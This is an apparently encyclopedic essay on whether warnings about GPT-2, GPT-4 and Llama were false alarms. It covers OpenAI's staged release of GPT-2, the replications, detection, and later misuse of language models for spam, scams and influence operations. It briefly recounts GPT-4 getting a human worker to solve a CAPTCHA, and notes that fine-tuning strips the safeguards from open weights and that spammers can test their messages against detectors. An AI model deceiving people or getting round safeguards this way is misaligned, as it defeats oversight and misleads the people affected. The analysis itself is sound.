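# Did early warnings about GPT-2, GPT-4 and Llama cry wolf?

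## What makes a warning a false alarm

To cry wolf is to raise an alarm that proves false. Critics accuse researchers, companies and campaigners of this when they called a new artificial intelligence (AI) system dangerous and it then came into general use without the disaster they had feared. The critics usually add that these people have lost credibility and that the public may discount their next warnings.

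In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. In *Some of All Fears*, the columnist Andrew Sharp (2026) responded by pointing to Amodei's record. Sharp wrote that in 2019 Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI believed the program GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. He saw this as the start of "dramatic hand-wringing over relatively innocuous technology for nearly a decade".

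The accusation rests mainly on three warnings, the oldest of which concerned GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. That same year, researchers, senators and protesters warned Meta, the owner of Facebook, against letting anyone download its Llama models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later recalled "a lot of noise" from such objections, in remarks quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026).

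### Language models, weights and open weights

GPT-2, GPT-4 and Llama are language models, which are programs that predict the next piece of text. During training, developers feed the program a passage from a web page or a book, and it assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the program slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The developers repeat this many billions of times. To produce text, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Predicting the next line of a legal contract or a piece of software well takes a lot of information about law or software, which is why a model trained this way can also answer questions and write code. Later versions can operate a computer.

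The adjustments change a long list of numbers, which engineers call the model's weights or parameters. These numbers hold whatever the model has learned (Shibuya 2022, *GPT-2*). The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them, ten times as many as its predecessor, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Its weights fit on a memory stick. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the largest Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion.

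Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. A company can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access to the model, or it can publish them. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. When Llama 2 came out in 2023, Fast Company Middle East contrasted it with GPT-4. OpenAI charged for GPT-4, while Meta let almost anyone use Llama 2 for free, for business or research. Meta preferred the term "open source", but purists objected because the company had not released the training data.

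A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether, but it has none of these options once it releases the weights. Nobody can recall the files after release, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, and users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further on their own examples. Anyone who objects to an open release therefore has to do so beforehand, when there is least evidence about what people will do with the model. It is also hard to say when such a warning can be judged a false alarm, because the files stay in circulation and somebody may find a harmful use for them years later.

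### Five things that "crying wolf" runs together

In the fable attributed to Aesop, a shepherd boy amuses himself by shouting that a wolf is at the flock. The villagers come running and find nothing. He does it again. When a wolf does come, nobody believes him, and he loses the sheep.

The boy in the fable lies, but in current use a person who cries wolf may only be mistaken, and writers on AI use the phrase in both senses. Sharp allows that the people he attacks may be "well-intentioned and sincere". Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, instead describes the industry's frightening forecasts as "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, is more concerned with how the fable ends, and fears that after years of melodrama people will shrug when artificial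 general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can do) really arrives.

Lies and mistakes are only two of the things that the phrase covers. There are at least five, and they deserve very different responses.

A warning is a lie if the speaker knows it is false or knowingly exaggerates it. One story about GPT-4 comes close to that, if its critics are right. In the system card, the document describing the model and its tests, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got a human worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions by which people had helped the model. The omission made the story misleading, but it does not show that anyone meant to mislead. Quanta Magazine suggests a possible motive, that a frightening product may be the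 best advertising, but qualifies it with "perhaps".

An honest error is a sincere warning of something that does not happen. After the gas attacks of the First World War, a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilization. The prime minister may have believed this, but armies almost never used chemical weapons in the next war, as the political scientist John Mueller (2026) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*.

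A premature warning names a harm that does occur, but later than the speaker said or with a more capable system. In October 2026 a run of critical flaws in widely used software came to light, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. Someone who had forecast such a wave for 2023, from the models of that year, would have been wrong about the date and the system but right about the kind of danger. This category should be applied strictly, because anyone with a failed forecast can call it premature and keep waiting for the harm to occur.

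Sometimes a harm fails to occur because people acted on the warning. The standard example is the Year 2000 computer bug. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might take the year 2000 for 1900. Engineers warned of failures in banks, power grids and air traffic control. Companies and governments spent years repairing their software, at a cost commonly estimated in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Few important systems failed on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the problem had been a hoax. People still dispute how large a disaster the repairs averted. Countries that started late and spent much less, including Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. Sceptics concluded that much of the money had been wasted, while defenders replied that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Since anyone can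 claim after a failed alarm that the warning prevented the harm, the claim needs evidence that somebody acted on the warning and that the action could have made the difference.

Finally, some precautions guard against unlikely harms. A family that insures its house does not expect a fire, and thirty years without one do not make the insurance a mistake. Similarly, many warnings about AI come from people who think a disaster is unlikely but would be so bad that even a small chance of it calls for action.

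Real cases can fall between these categories. *Should we cry "wolf"?*, an online discussion among people worried about AI, imagines a real wolf the size of a chihuahua, which will do no serious damage. One argument for shouting is that villagers who ignore a tiny wolf will get used to ignoring bigger ones. The argument against is that villagers take "wolf" to mean a beast that will eat them all, so they will think the shepherds lied and stay at home next time. A participant suggested shouting something true, namely that the village should prepare for a real wolf. The shepherds in this story exaggerate a small danger to draw attention to a large one they believe in, so their warning falls somewhere between the boy's lie and an honest error.

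### Four questions to ask of any warning

A warning is a false alarm, in the strict sense, if the harm did not occur in the period and under the conditions that the speaker stated. Applying this definition requires knowing what harm the speaker claimed, from which system, by when, and with what probability.

Most warnings address only some of these questions. Besides the GPT-2 warning, Sharp lists three by Amodei and one by Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. Ball also reports Hubinger's estimate in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

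| Warning | Harm | System | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026 | Takeover of the internet by a botnet | A swarm of AI agents | 6 to 12 months | None ("could") |
| Amodei, 2025 | Loss of half of entry-level jobs, 20% unemployment | AI in general | "Soon" | None ("could") |
| Amodei, on catastrophe | Catastrophic impact on human civilization | AI in general | No date | 10 to 25% |
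| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | AI in general | Ten years | Above 10% |

The botnet warning's time window ends between March and September 2027, so in December 2026 nobody can yet call it false. Even if no takeover has happened by autumn 2027, that might not show the warning was false, because Amodei wrote that a swarm could be *capable* of the takeover, and a capability can exist without anyone using it.

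Hubinger gives a harm, a date and a probability, but his warning is still hard to refute. If we take his figure as exactly 10%, and humanity is still here in 2036, the outcome he thought nine times as likely will have happened. Survival would also barely favour a sceptic who put the risk at 1%. The sceptic gave survival a probability of 0.99 and Hubinger gave it 0.90, so the evidence would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. A long series of such forecasts is easier to test. If a forecaster rates a hundred separate dangers at 10% each, about ten should happen, and if none does, the forecaster is an alarmist.

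Sharp calls the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable", which is a fair complaint about a catastrophe with no date. But it conflicts with the charge of crying wolf, because an unfalsifiable warning cannot have been proved false. A critic who holds that a particular warning failed has to show that it was definite enough to fail. Similarly, LeCun told a United Nations meeting in 2026 that the dangers of open AI were "very widely overstated" (transcribed in Belshaw 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He may be right, but one can check this only against people who said how large they thought the dangers were.

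The answers also have to come from the original warning, since later versions tend to be stronger. In a 2019 passage quoted by Shibuya, OpenAI said it was withholding the full GPT-2 model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". That is milder than "too dangerous to release", and it refers to misuse rather than the end of the world.

### Rules, pauses and implied predictions

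Many warnings about AI were demands to withhold a model, stop training for six months, or license everything above a certain size. Making a demand is different from making a prediction. For example, a town that sets a speed limit outside a school isn't predicting that the next driver to break it will kill a child, and a year without accidents doesn't prove that the limit was foolish.

Critics often treat a warning as a failed prediction even when it gave no quantity or date. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), from the research group Internet Governance Project, opens with the 2023 letter, describes it as a call to pause "before runaway AI destroyed humanity", and observes that three years later "humans are still around". The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) placed the same letter in a line of failed prophecies, including a forecast by S. Dillon Ripley, secretary of the Smithsonian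 Institution, that 75% of all living animal species would die out before 2000. Ripley gave a quantity and a year, and he was wrong. The sentence that Reason quotes from the letter, that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", gives neither.

Critics can fairly infer a modest prediction from a demand. Rules cost money and delay useful work, so anyone who proposes one must think the danger is likely or serious enough to justify it. A demand can also imply a date. The 2023 signatories wanted the laboratories to pause "immediately", which makes little sense unless the danger might be close, so critics can reasonably ask them how close.

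Anyone who proposes a threshold for restricting AI models is also making a claim about particular models. Several proposals used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a rough measure of its capabilities. According to Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile review of that year's debate, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, proposed banning open models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Llama 2 was already over that limit. Techdirt says this and similar proposals "claimed that past thresholds would bring DOOM".

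People can propose a ban on AI models above a compute limit because of a 2% risk, without forecasting a disaster. Their proposal is better read as a judgment that models just above the limit are dangerous enough to forbid, and later events can count against that judgment too. Training the largest Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 380 times the proposed limit. If models exceed a limit by such margins for years and the harm it was meant to prevent does not appear, its sponsors probably misjudged the danger at that level, whether or not they forecast a disaster.

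Techdirt also quotes the investor Krishnan Rohit on where proposed limits tend to be set: "It’s always just a bit higher than where we are today." Sponsors can answer that a sensible regulator raises a limit as evidence comes in. That is a good answer if they said when they proposed the old limit what they expected from models above it, and later admitted that it had not happened, but Rohit has a point if they raised the limit without explanation.

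## OpenAI withholds GPT-2 in 2019

The first of the three warnings came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and explained why it was withholding the full model. OpenAI was then a small non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, which Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded in 2015. Seven people wrote the post, including Dario Amodei, whose record Sharp attacks, and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director. By 2024, Clark saw a big problem in justifying policy with "imagined future risks" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

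### What the model could do

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the text of 8 million web pages. The researchers found the pages through links on the forum Reddit that had earned at least three points from users, a rough sign that someone had thought the pages worth reading. OpenAI kept the design of its previous model, GPT, but made both the model and its training data more than ten times larger.

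GPT-2's best-known sample begins with two human-written sentences about scientists in the Andes who find a herd of unicorns that speak perfect English. The continuation reads like a news report and includes a made-up evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, but it describes the unicorns as four-horned. OpenAI needed ten attempts to produce it, according to Cockburn's (2019) article for The Independent, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*.

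OpenAI got reasonable samples from GPT-2 about half the time on subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*. The model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. It repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tried a half-size version of GPT-2 later that year. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, Mitchell (2019) recounts typing in the false statement that vaccines have been shown to cause autism. After several runs, she got a fluent passage that supported the claim with links to two real scientific papers, neither of which had anything to do with vaccines or autism. The passage also contradicted itself. Another run produced the sentence "When you boil water, it turns into iced water." Mitchell doubts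 that such programs understand anything, but after reading the vaccine passage she "began to understand why OpenAI hesitated".

GPT-2 also did better than earlier programs in tests. In one called LAMBADA, a program has to predict the last word of a passage, which usually takes some grasp of the whole passage. GPT-2 got 63% of the words right, against 59% for the best earlier program and more than 95% for people. Its lead over earlier programs was far larger in perplexity, which is one divided by the (geometric) average probability a program gives to the right word. A program that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. GPT-2 scored 8.6 on LAMBADA. The previous record was 99, and people score between 1 and 2.

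### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI listed four malicious uses that it could imagine for models of this kind:

- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- automating the production of abusive or faked posts for social media
- automating spam and phishing, which means messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money

Just before this, OpenAI listed four good uses, including writing assistants and better translation. It also wrote that text generators, together with programs that made fake images, audio and video, were already making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper, and that the public would have to become more sceptical of text on the internet.

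OpenAI said it was worried that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It therefore released only a much smaller version of GPT-2 and the code for generating text from it, and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

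OpenAI also did not expect to keep others from having such a model permanently. "Some researchers have the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results", it wrote. It thought withholding the weights would limit how many organizations could do so at first and give people in the field more time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI promised to discuss the subject publicly again in six months.

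The warning is clear about the harms but gives no date or probability. It also covers a whole class of systems, of which GPT-2 was an early and fairly weak member, so showing that GPT-2 did little damage would not be enough to refute it. But a worry about language models in general is a weak reason to withhold one model, and OpenAI did not say how much harm it expected from GPT-2.

### "Too dangerous to release"

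OpenAI's post does not contain the word "dangerous", but newspapers were using it within hours. OpenAI had emailed the news to selected journalists, who agreed not to publish before a set time. The Next Web reported soon afterwards that this was why many stories about an AI too dangerous to release came out together on 14 February. Because the stories came out together, it is hard to credit any one journalist with the phrase. The Guardian was among the first to use it, reporting in a headline that day that the text generator "may be too dangerous to release, say creators".

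The next day, Cockburn's article in The Independent dropped the "may be" in its headline, "AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators". The article quotes OpenAI several times, but none of the quotations contains that phrase or anything as definite. According to the headline of a World Economic Forum article (2019), the scientists "think" the program is too dangerous. On 17 February, a TechCrunch headline called it "so good, it’s considered too dangerous to release", without specifying who considered it so. A week later, TechTalks' *Why OpenAI’s fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019) picked out that headline among others.

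OpenAI tried to correct the impression. According to The Next Web, it said it wasn't completely sure GPT-2 was safe, but hadn't meant that it knew the model was dangerous, and that it was more concerned about text generators in general. The Next Web partly blamed OpenAI for sending journalists one email that was half about a new system and half about the ethics of publishing such systems. It also blamed the headline writers, and said that GPT-2 was "clearly" not too dangerous to release. In November the same outlet announced the full release under the title *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). The joke relied on readers remembering the phrase, which no longer included the qualifiers "may be" and "say creators".

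The phrase has some basis in OpenAI's conduct, since a laboratory that refuses to publish a model for fear of misuse has judged, at least for the moment, that publishing it is too risky. David Luan, a vice president of OpenAI, also encouraged the fear when he told Wired that someone with malicious intent might be able to generate "high quality fake news", a remark that the World Economic Forum article repeats. But the phrase leaves out OpenAI's doubts and the specific dangers it was worried about, which were spam and fake news. People who saw only the headline could imagine almost any danger. Sharp's version, in which Amodei and his colleagues believed GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, overstates how certain they were.

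### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, calls this a staged release, in which the laboratory publishes larger and larger versions and leaves time between them to study risks and benefits.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | Published with it |
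|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample output from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Six-month report and a standard contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and these figures still turn up in older articles.)

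OpenAI adopted its plan to release GPT-2 in stages only in May. In February it had promised to discuss its decision again after six months, but had not committed to releasing a larger version. When it published the 355-million-parameter version, it reasoned that this model was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full one, and that many others could already train something similar. It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with AI and security researchers. In August it said it expected to release the full model within a few months, unless partners' findings or misuse of the half-size model changed its mind.

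By November other groups had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI still went ahead with the last stage, saying it wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release to learn from and to help researchers detect the model's output.

A staged release works well as a safety measure if misuse grows gradually with model size, because the smaller versions then give some warning about the larger ones. It works less well if misuse starts only when the text becomes good enough to be useful to criminals. In that case every version below the threshold will look harmless, and the developer will discover the threshold only after releasing a model that crosses it, when nobody can recall the weights.

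Several other developers copied the practice. The company Hugging Face decided not to release its large GPT-2 model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, a similar system for generating news articles. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own generator.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI asked four institutions to study the models while it was still withholding the largest. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's articles. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged the articles credible, while 83% judged real New York Times articles credible. A person had chosen the GPT-2 articles from among the model's better attempts, much as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. Unselected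 articles, with errors such as burning water, would presumably have seemed less credible.

For the final release the Cornell researchers compared three sizes of the model. On a scale of credibility up to 10, the texts scored as follows:

| Model | Credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

OpenAI took the full model's small gain in credibility over the 774-million version, 0.19 points, as a reason to publish it. That reasoning is sound as far as credibility is concerned, since anyone could already download the smaller version. The small gain also suggests that OpenAI had been withholding a model hardly more convincing than the one it had released in August. But to do harm, a fake article must also reach people and change what they think or do, and the larger model might have other advantages, such as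 needing fewer attempts to produce a usable text.

GPT-2's output turned out to be hard to detect. OpenAI built a detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. It caught about 95% of the text from the full model. OpenAI did not consider this accurate enough to rely on without human judgment and other clues, such as information about the account that posted a text.

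An accuracy of 95% is not enough when machine-written posts are rare. Suppose a website receives a million posts, programs wrote 1% of them, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but it will also flag 49,500 of the 990,000 posts that people wrote, so more than four out of five flagged posts will be human-written. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more for practical use. At that accuracy, about nine in ten flagged posts in this example would be machine-written.

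Text from larger models was harder to recognize as machine-written, and fine-tuning made detection harder still. Researchers could improve on the detector OpenAI published, but spammers could use it to check which messages would get through.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies' centre on terrorism and extremism tested whether extremists could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda. They fine-tuned it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist texts, and the resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. Automatic detectors were not accurate on this material, although they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that such misuse was possible, but not that extremists wanted the help, and they already had plenty of propaganda of their own.

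OpenAI also looked for misuse, and in November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no instance of anyone doing it. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat, and thought misuse would become more likely as such programs became more reliable and coherent.

This finding is evidence against the warning if the warning meant that GPT-2 would do serious damage within months. But OpenAI published the finding on the day it released the full model, so it could not reflect public use of that model. For the first three months the public had only the smallest version, and for the next three a version less than a quarter of the full size. What happened with the four misuses after 2019 is a separate question, and much of it was due to later, more capable models.

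### Students rebuild the model

OpenAI had predicted that others would reproduce its work, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Students made two of the best-documented attempts, and they made opposite decisions about whether to publish.

Connor Leahy was a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he describes spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the replication, mostly in April and May. Google lent him the expensive part, its specialized chips, for free through a programme for researchers, and the training took about a week. In June, Leahy announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

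One or more people persuaded Leahy to keep the model private, and he thanked everyone who had argued with him. By then he also knew that it was far weaker than he had thought. Leahy's *Addendum* reports a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, against 8.6 for the original, and says the model was probably less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He still held it back because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because publishing it would undermine his message.

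In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a full-size replica. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, their write-up with colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, although they too had support from Google. They adapted the published code for Grover and rebuilt the training data from Reddit links. Their model's perplexities were similar to OpenAI's on most of the tests they tried.

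They gave two reasons for publishing. First, OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and they had just shown that many other people could copy it too. Second, they argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting text that such models generate, so withholding them made detection harder. The detector that OpenAI published in November was itself built on a language model, which lends some support to the second argument. But OpenAI had released about 250,000 samples of text for each version in May, so researchers could already work on detection without the full weights.

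The two attempts also show that the hardware and the published paper were not enough to reproduce GPT-2. Leahy used, by his own account, at least as much computing power as OpenAI, but got a much worse model because he set up the training differently. The Brown students succeeded a few months later, starting from better code. OpenAI's decision kept a model of GPT-2's full size and quality from the general public for about six months. That is not long, but OpenAI had claimed only to be delaying such models, and Leahy's restraint helped for part of that time.

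### Publicity stunt or precedent

Many researchers thought OpenAI just wanted attention. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the reaction he was hearing from specialists in language processing was largely negative. Critics said the model was nothing special and the only reason to withhold it was to generate media hype.

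The best evidence for the charge is how OpenAI handled the press. The language researcher Matt Gardner pointed out that journalists had seen results from the large model before publication, while no researcher he knew of had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up", he wrote, in a message that The Next Web reproduced. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had manipulated the press "whether intentional or not", even though it regarded embargoed emails as a normal way to announce research. OpenAI certainly sought coverage, but that does not show that it invented the worry, because a laboratory that wanted to start a public discussion would also have gone to journalists. OpenAI also admitted that it might be making a mistake and later spent money on outside studies. Both actions fit a sincere concern better than a stunt, though OpenAI could have been sincere and still enjoyed the publicity.

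The claim that GPT-2 was nothing special is half right. In another 2019 article, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, the Stanford student Eric Zelikman replied that critics were confusing the method with the result. The design was familiar, and most of the improvement came from more data and computing power. But GPT-2 lowered the perplexity on LAMBADA from 99 to 8.6, a large gain in the ability to keep track of a long text, which a writer of fake articles also needs.

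Yann LeCun made a different objection, joking on Twitter that every new human being can potentially spread fake news and conspiracy theories, so should we stop making babies? His point was that people already produced as much disinformation as they liked without GPT-2. Zelikman replied that a language model would lower the cost. Companies and governments had long paid people to pose as ordinary members of the public, which is known as astroturfing. Somebody had flooded the American telecommunications regulator with fake comments in favour of ending its net neutrality rules, and the comments were recognisable as fake because they were nearly identical. With a language model, the same person could produce thousands of different comments. They would be short, so GPT-2's tendency to drift off topic would hardly matter.

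Jeremy Howard told The Verge, in a remark that Zelikman quotes, that the technology existed to "totally fill Twitter, email, and the web up" with plausible prose. He thought this would drown out everyone else and be impossible to filter. His statement was more definite than anything OpenAI had written, which makes it a better candidate for a failed prediction from February 2019.

Some critics were more concerned with scientific practice than with motives. A company doesn't have to disclose how its product is designed, but OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as research and written an academic paper about it. Mitchell explains that researchers expect a paper to give enough information for others to repeat the work, and that nobody could verify the results without the weights and the data. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* took the opposite view to Zelikman's and called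 for full publication. *How to Share Dangerous AI* (2019), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the decision had "rankled many" in the field, but concluded that powerful models needed some sort of gatekeeping and that staged release might provide it.

This objection is stronger against OpenAI's February decision than against what it did afterwards. From May onwards, OpenAI let outsiders examine the full model, which was a reasonable compromise between secrecy and publication, although OpenAI still chose the examiners.

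The main defence of OpenAI was that withholding GPT-2 would help the field prepare for more dangerous models, even if GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous. Zelikman thought it "probably won't break the internet", and he correctly expected somebody to publish a copy within months. He still wanted researchers to argue about release rules over a model with modest risks, so that they would have some expectations and guidelines before a more dangerous one came along. Clark gave a similar reason in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

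Several people outside OpenAI partly agreed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had achieved little in this case because the work was so easy to copy, but might be useful as a precedent. (In 2026 Anthropic, the company Amodei now heads, kept its model Claude Mythos from general release.) Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the attempt at a careful release process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had used the same process for Grover with much less publicity.

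Etzioni's remark points to the weakness in the argument from precedent. A fire drill is useful without a fire, as long as people know it is a drill. Researchers who read OpenAI's post could see that it was partly a rehearsal. But most people saw a headline saying that a program was too dangerous to release, and nine months later they saw that OpenAI had released it and nothing much had happened.

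## What became of the harms predicted for GPT-2

The misuses OpenAI listed in February 2019 did appear, but mostly years later and with far better models. There is no well-documented case of GPT-2 itself doing serious damage.

### The silence of 2019

During the staged release, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organized hate movements. It found discussion of misuse there, which it attributed to press coverage and which had declined by mid-May. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the people discussing misuse understood little about machine learning and showed no sign of having the resources or plans to go further. OpenAI could hardly observe skilled groups working for governments, and it knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

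How much we can infer from OpenAI finding no campaigns depends on how likely it was to notice one. If it would have noticed nine in ten amateur campaigns but only one in ten run by a government, then finding none would cut the odds of an amateur campaign by nine tenths and the odds of a government campaign by one tenth. So the lack of detected campaigns is good evidence that amateurs did not rush to misuse the smaller versions, but very weak evidence about governments. The years after November 2019 are a better test, because anyone could then download the full model.

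One person did use GPT-2 for a misuse on OpenAI's list, as a test. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, had it write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, and submitted them to a government website. He stopped when they made up more than half of all the comments, and then withdrew them. People who tried to tell them from real comments did no better than chance. GPT-2 was therefore good enough for at least one of the predicted misuses, the flood of varied fake comments that Zelikman had described. The lack of reported malicious use in 2019 was probably due less to the model's limits than to how few people had both the skill and the wish to do harm.

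### The four misuses since 2019

Spam was the first of the four harms to appear in quantity, and it came from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its models through an API, which lets other companies' programs send text to a model and get text back. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content and malicious software, but it also found more people than it expected advertising dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies. It had limited the length of GPT-3's output because it feared long fake articles, but the limit had little effect on violations of its rules. It came to think that short posts boosting misleading material might be the greater risk.

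Phishing and other scams followed. In October 2025 OpenAI described Chinese-language users who drafted phishing messages in several languages, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. A group probably based in Cambodia used ChatGPT to translate its messages and invent senders for them. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* reported on a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers prompted ChatGPT by hand for some messages and left others to an automated chatbot. This is close to the automated deception OpenAI had imagined in 2019, but seven years later OpenAI still called the combination of manual prompting and an automated chatbot unusual.

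Scams may well do more damage than the other three misuses, but it is hard to tell how much of it language models cause. Romance scams are much older than AI, and the victim of a phishing email usually cannot tell whether a program wrote it. OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to identify scams more often than to carry them out. Even if that is right, it is a poor measure of harm, because one request can produce a scam message that goes to thousands of people, while one request to check a message usually protects one person.

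Fake social media posts have been common and mostly ineffective. In 2024 OpenAI reported on operations that used its models to write articles and posts about elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union. None went viral, according to Straight Arrow News (2024). By 2026 operators were automating more of the work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked for code to log in to several platforms and manage interactions there.

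Misleading news and impersonation succeeded most clearly in two campaigns, one Iranian and one Russian, that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few have scored above 2. It gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*.

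The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of them. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and help with the pitches to editors, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

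The Russian operators worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They spread a fake recording in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulted Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released another, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim. The operators also impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events useful for propaganda (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*).

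Even in these two cases, the marginal risk from ChatGPT, meaning the harm a model adds to what people could already do, may have been small. The Russian operators had it write fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings, but they mainly used it to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also ran a research centre, where local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for produced most of the published material themselves. OpenAI found that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

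OpenAI worried in 2019 that language models would make disinformation campaigns cheaper. The models did make the writing cheaper, but the Iranian campaign got its best results by persuading editors to publish articles, while its mass-produced comments went almost unread. This suggests that getting an audience was harder than producing the text.

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which can see how people use its own products but not what they do with models downloaded to their own computers. It publishes only the cases it has caught, and it has a commercial interest in seeming vigilant without making its product seem dangerous. The evidence is therefore enough to show that all four misuses occurred, but too incomplete to show how common they are.

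### Jack Clark's retrospective

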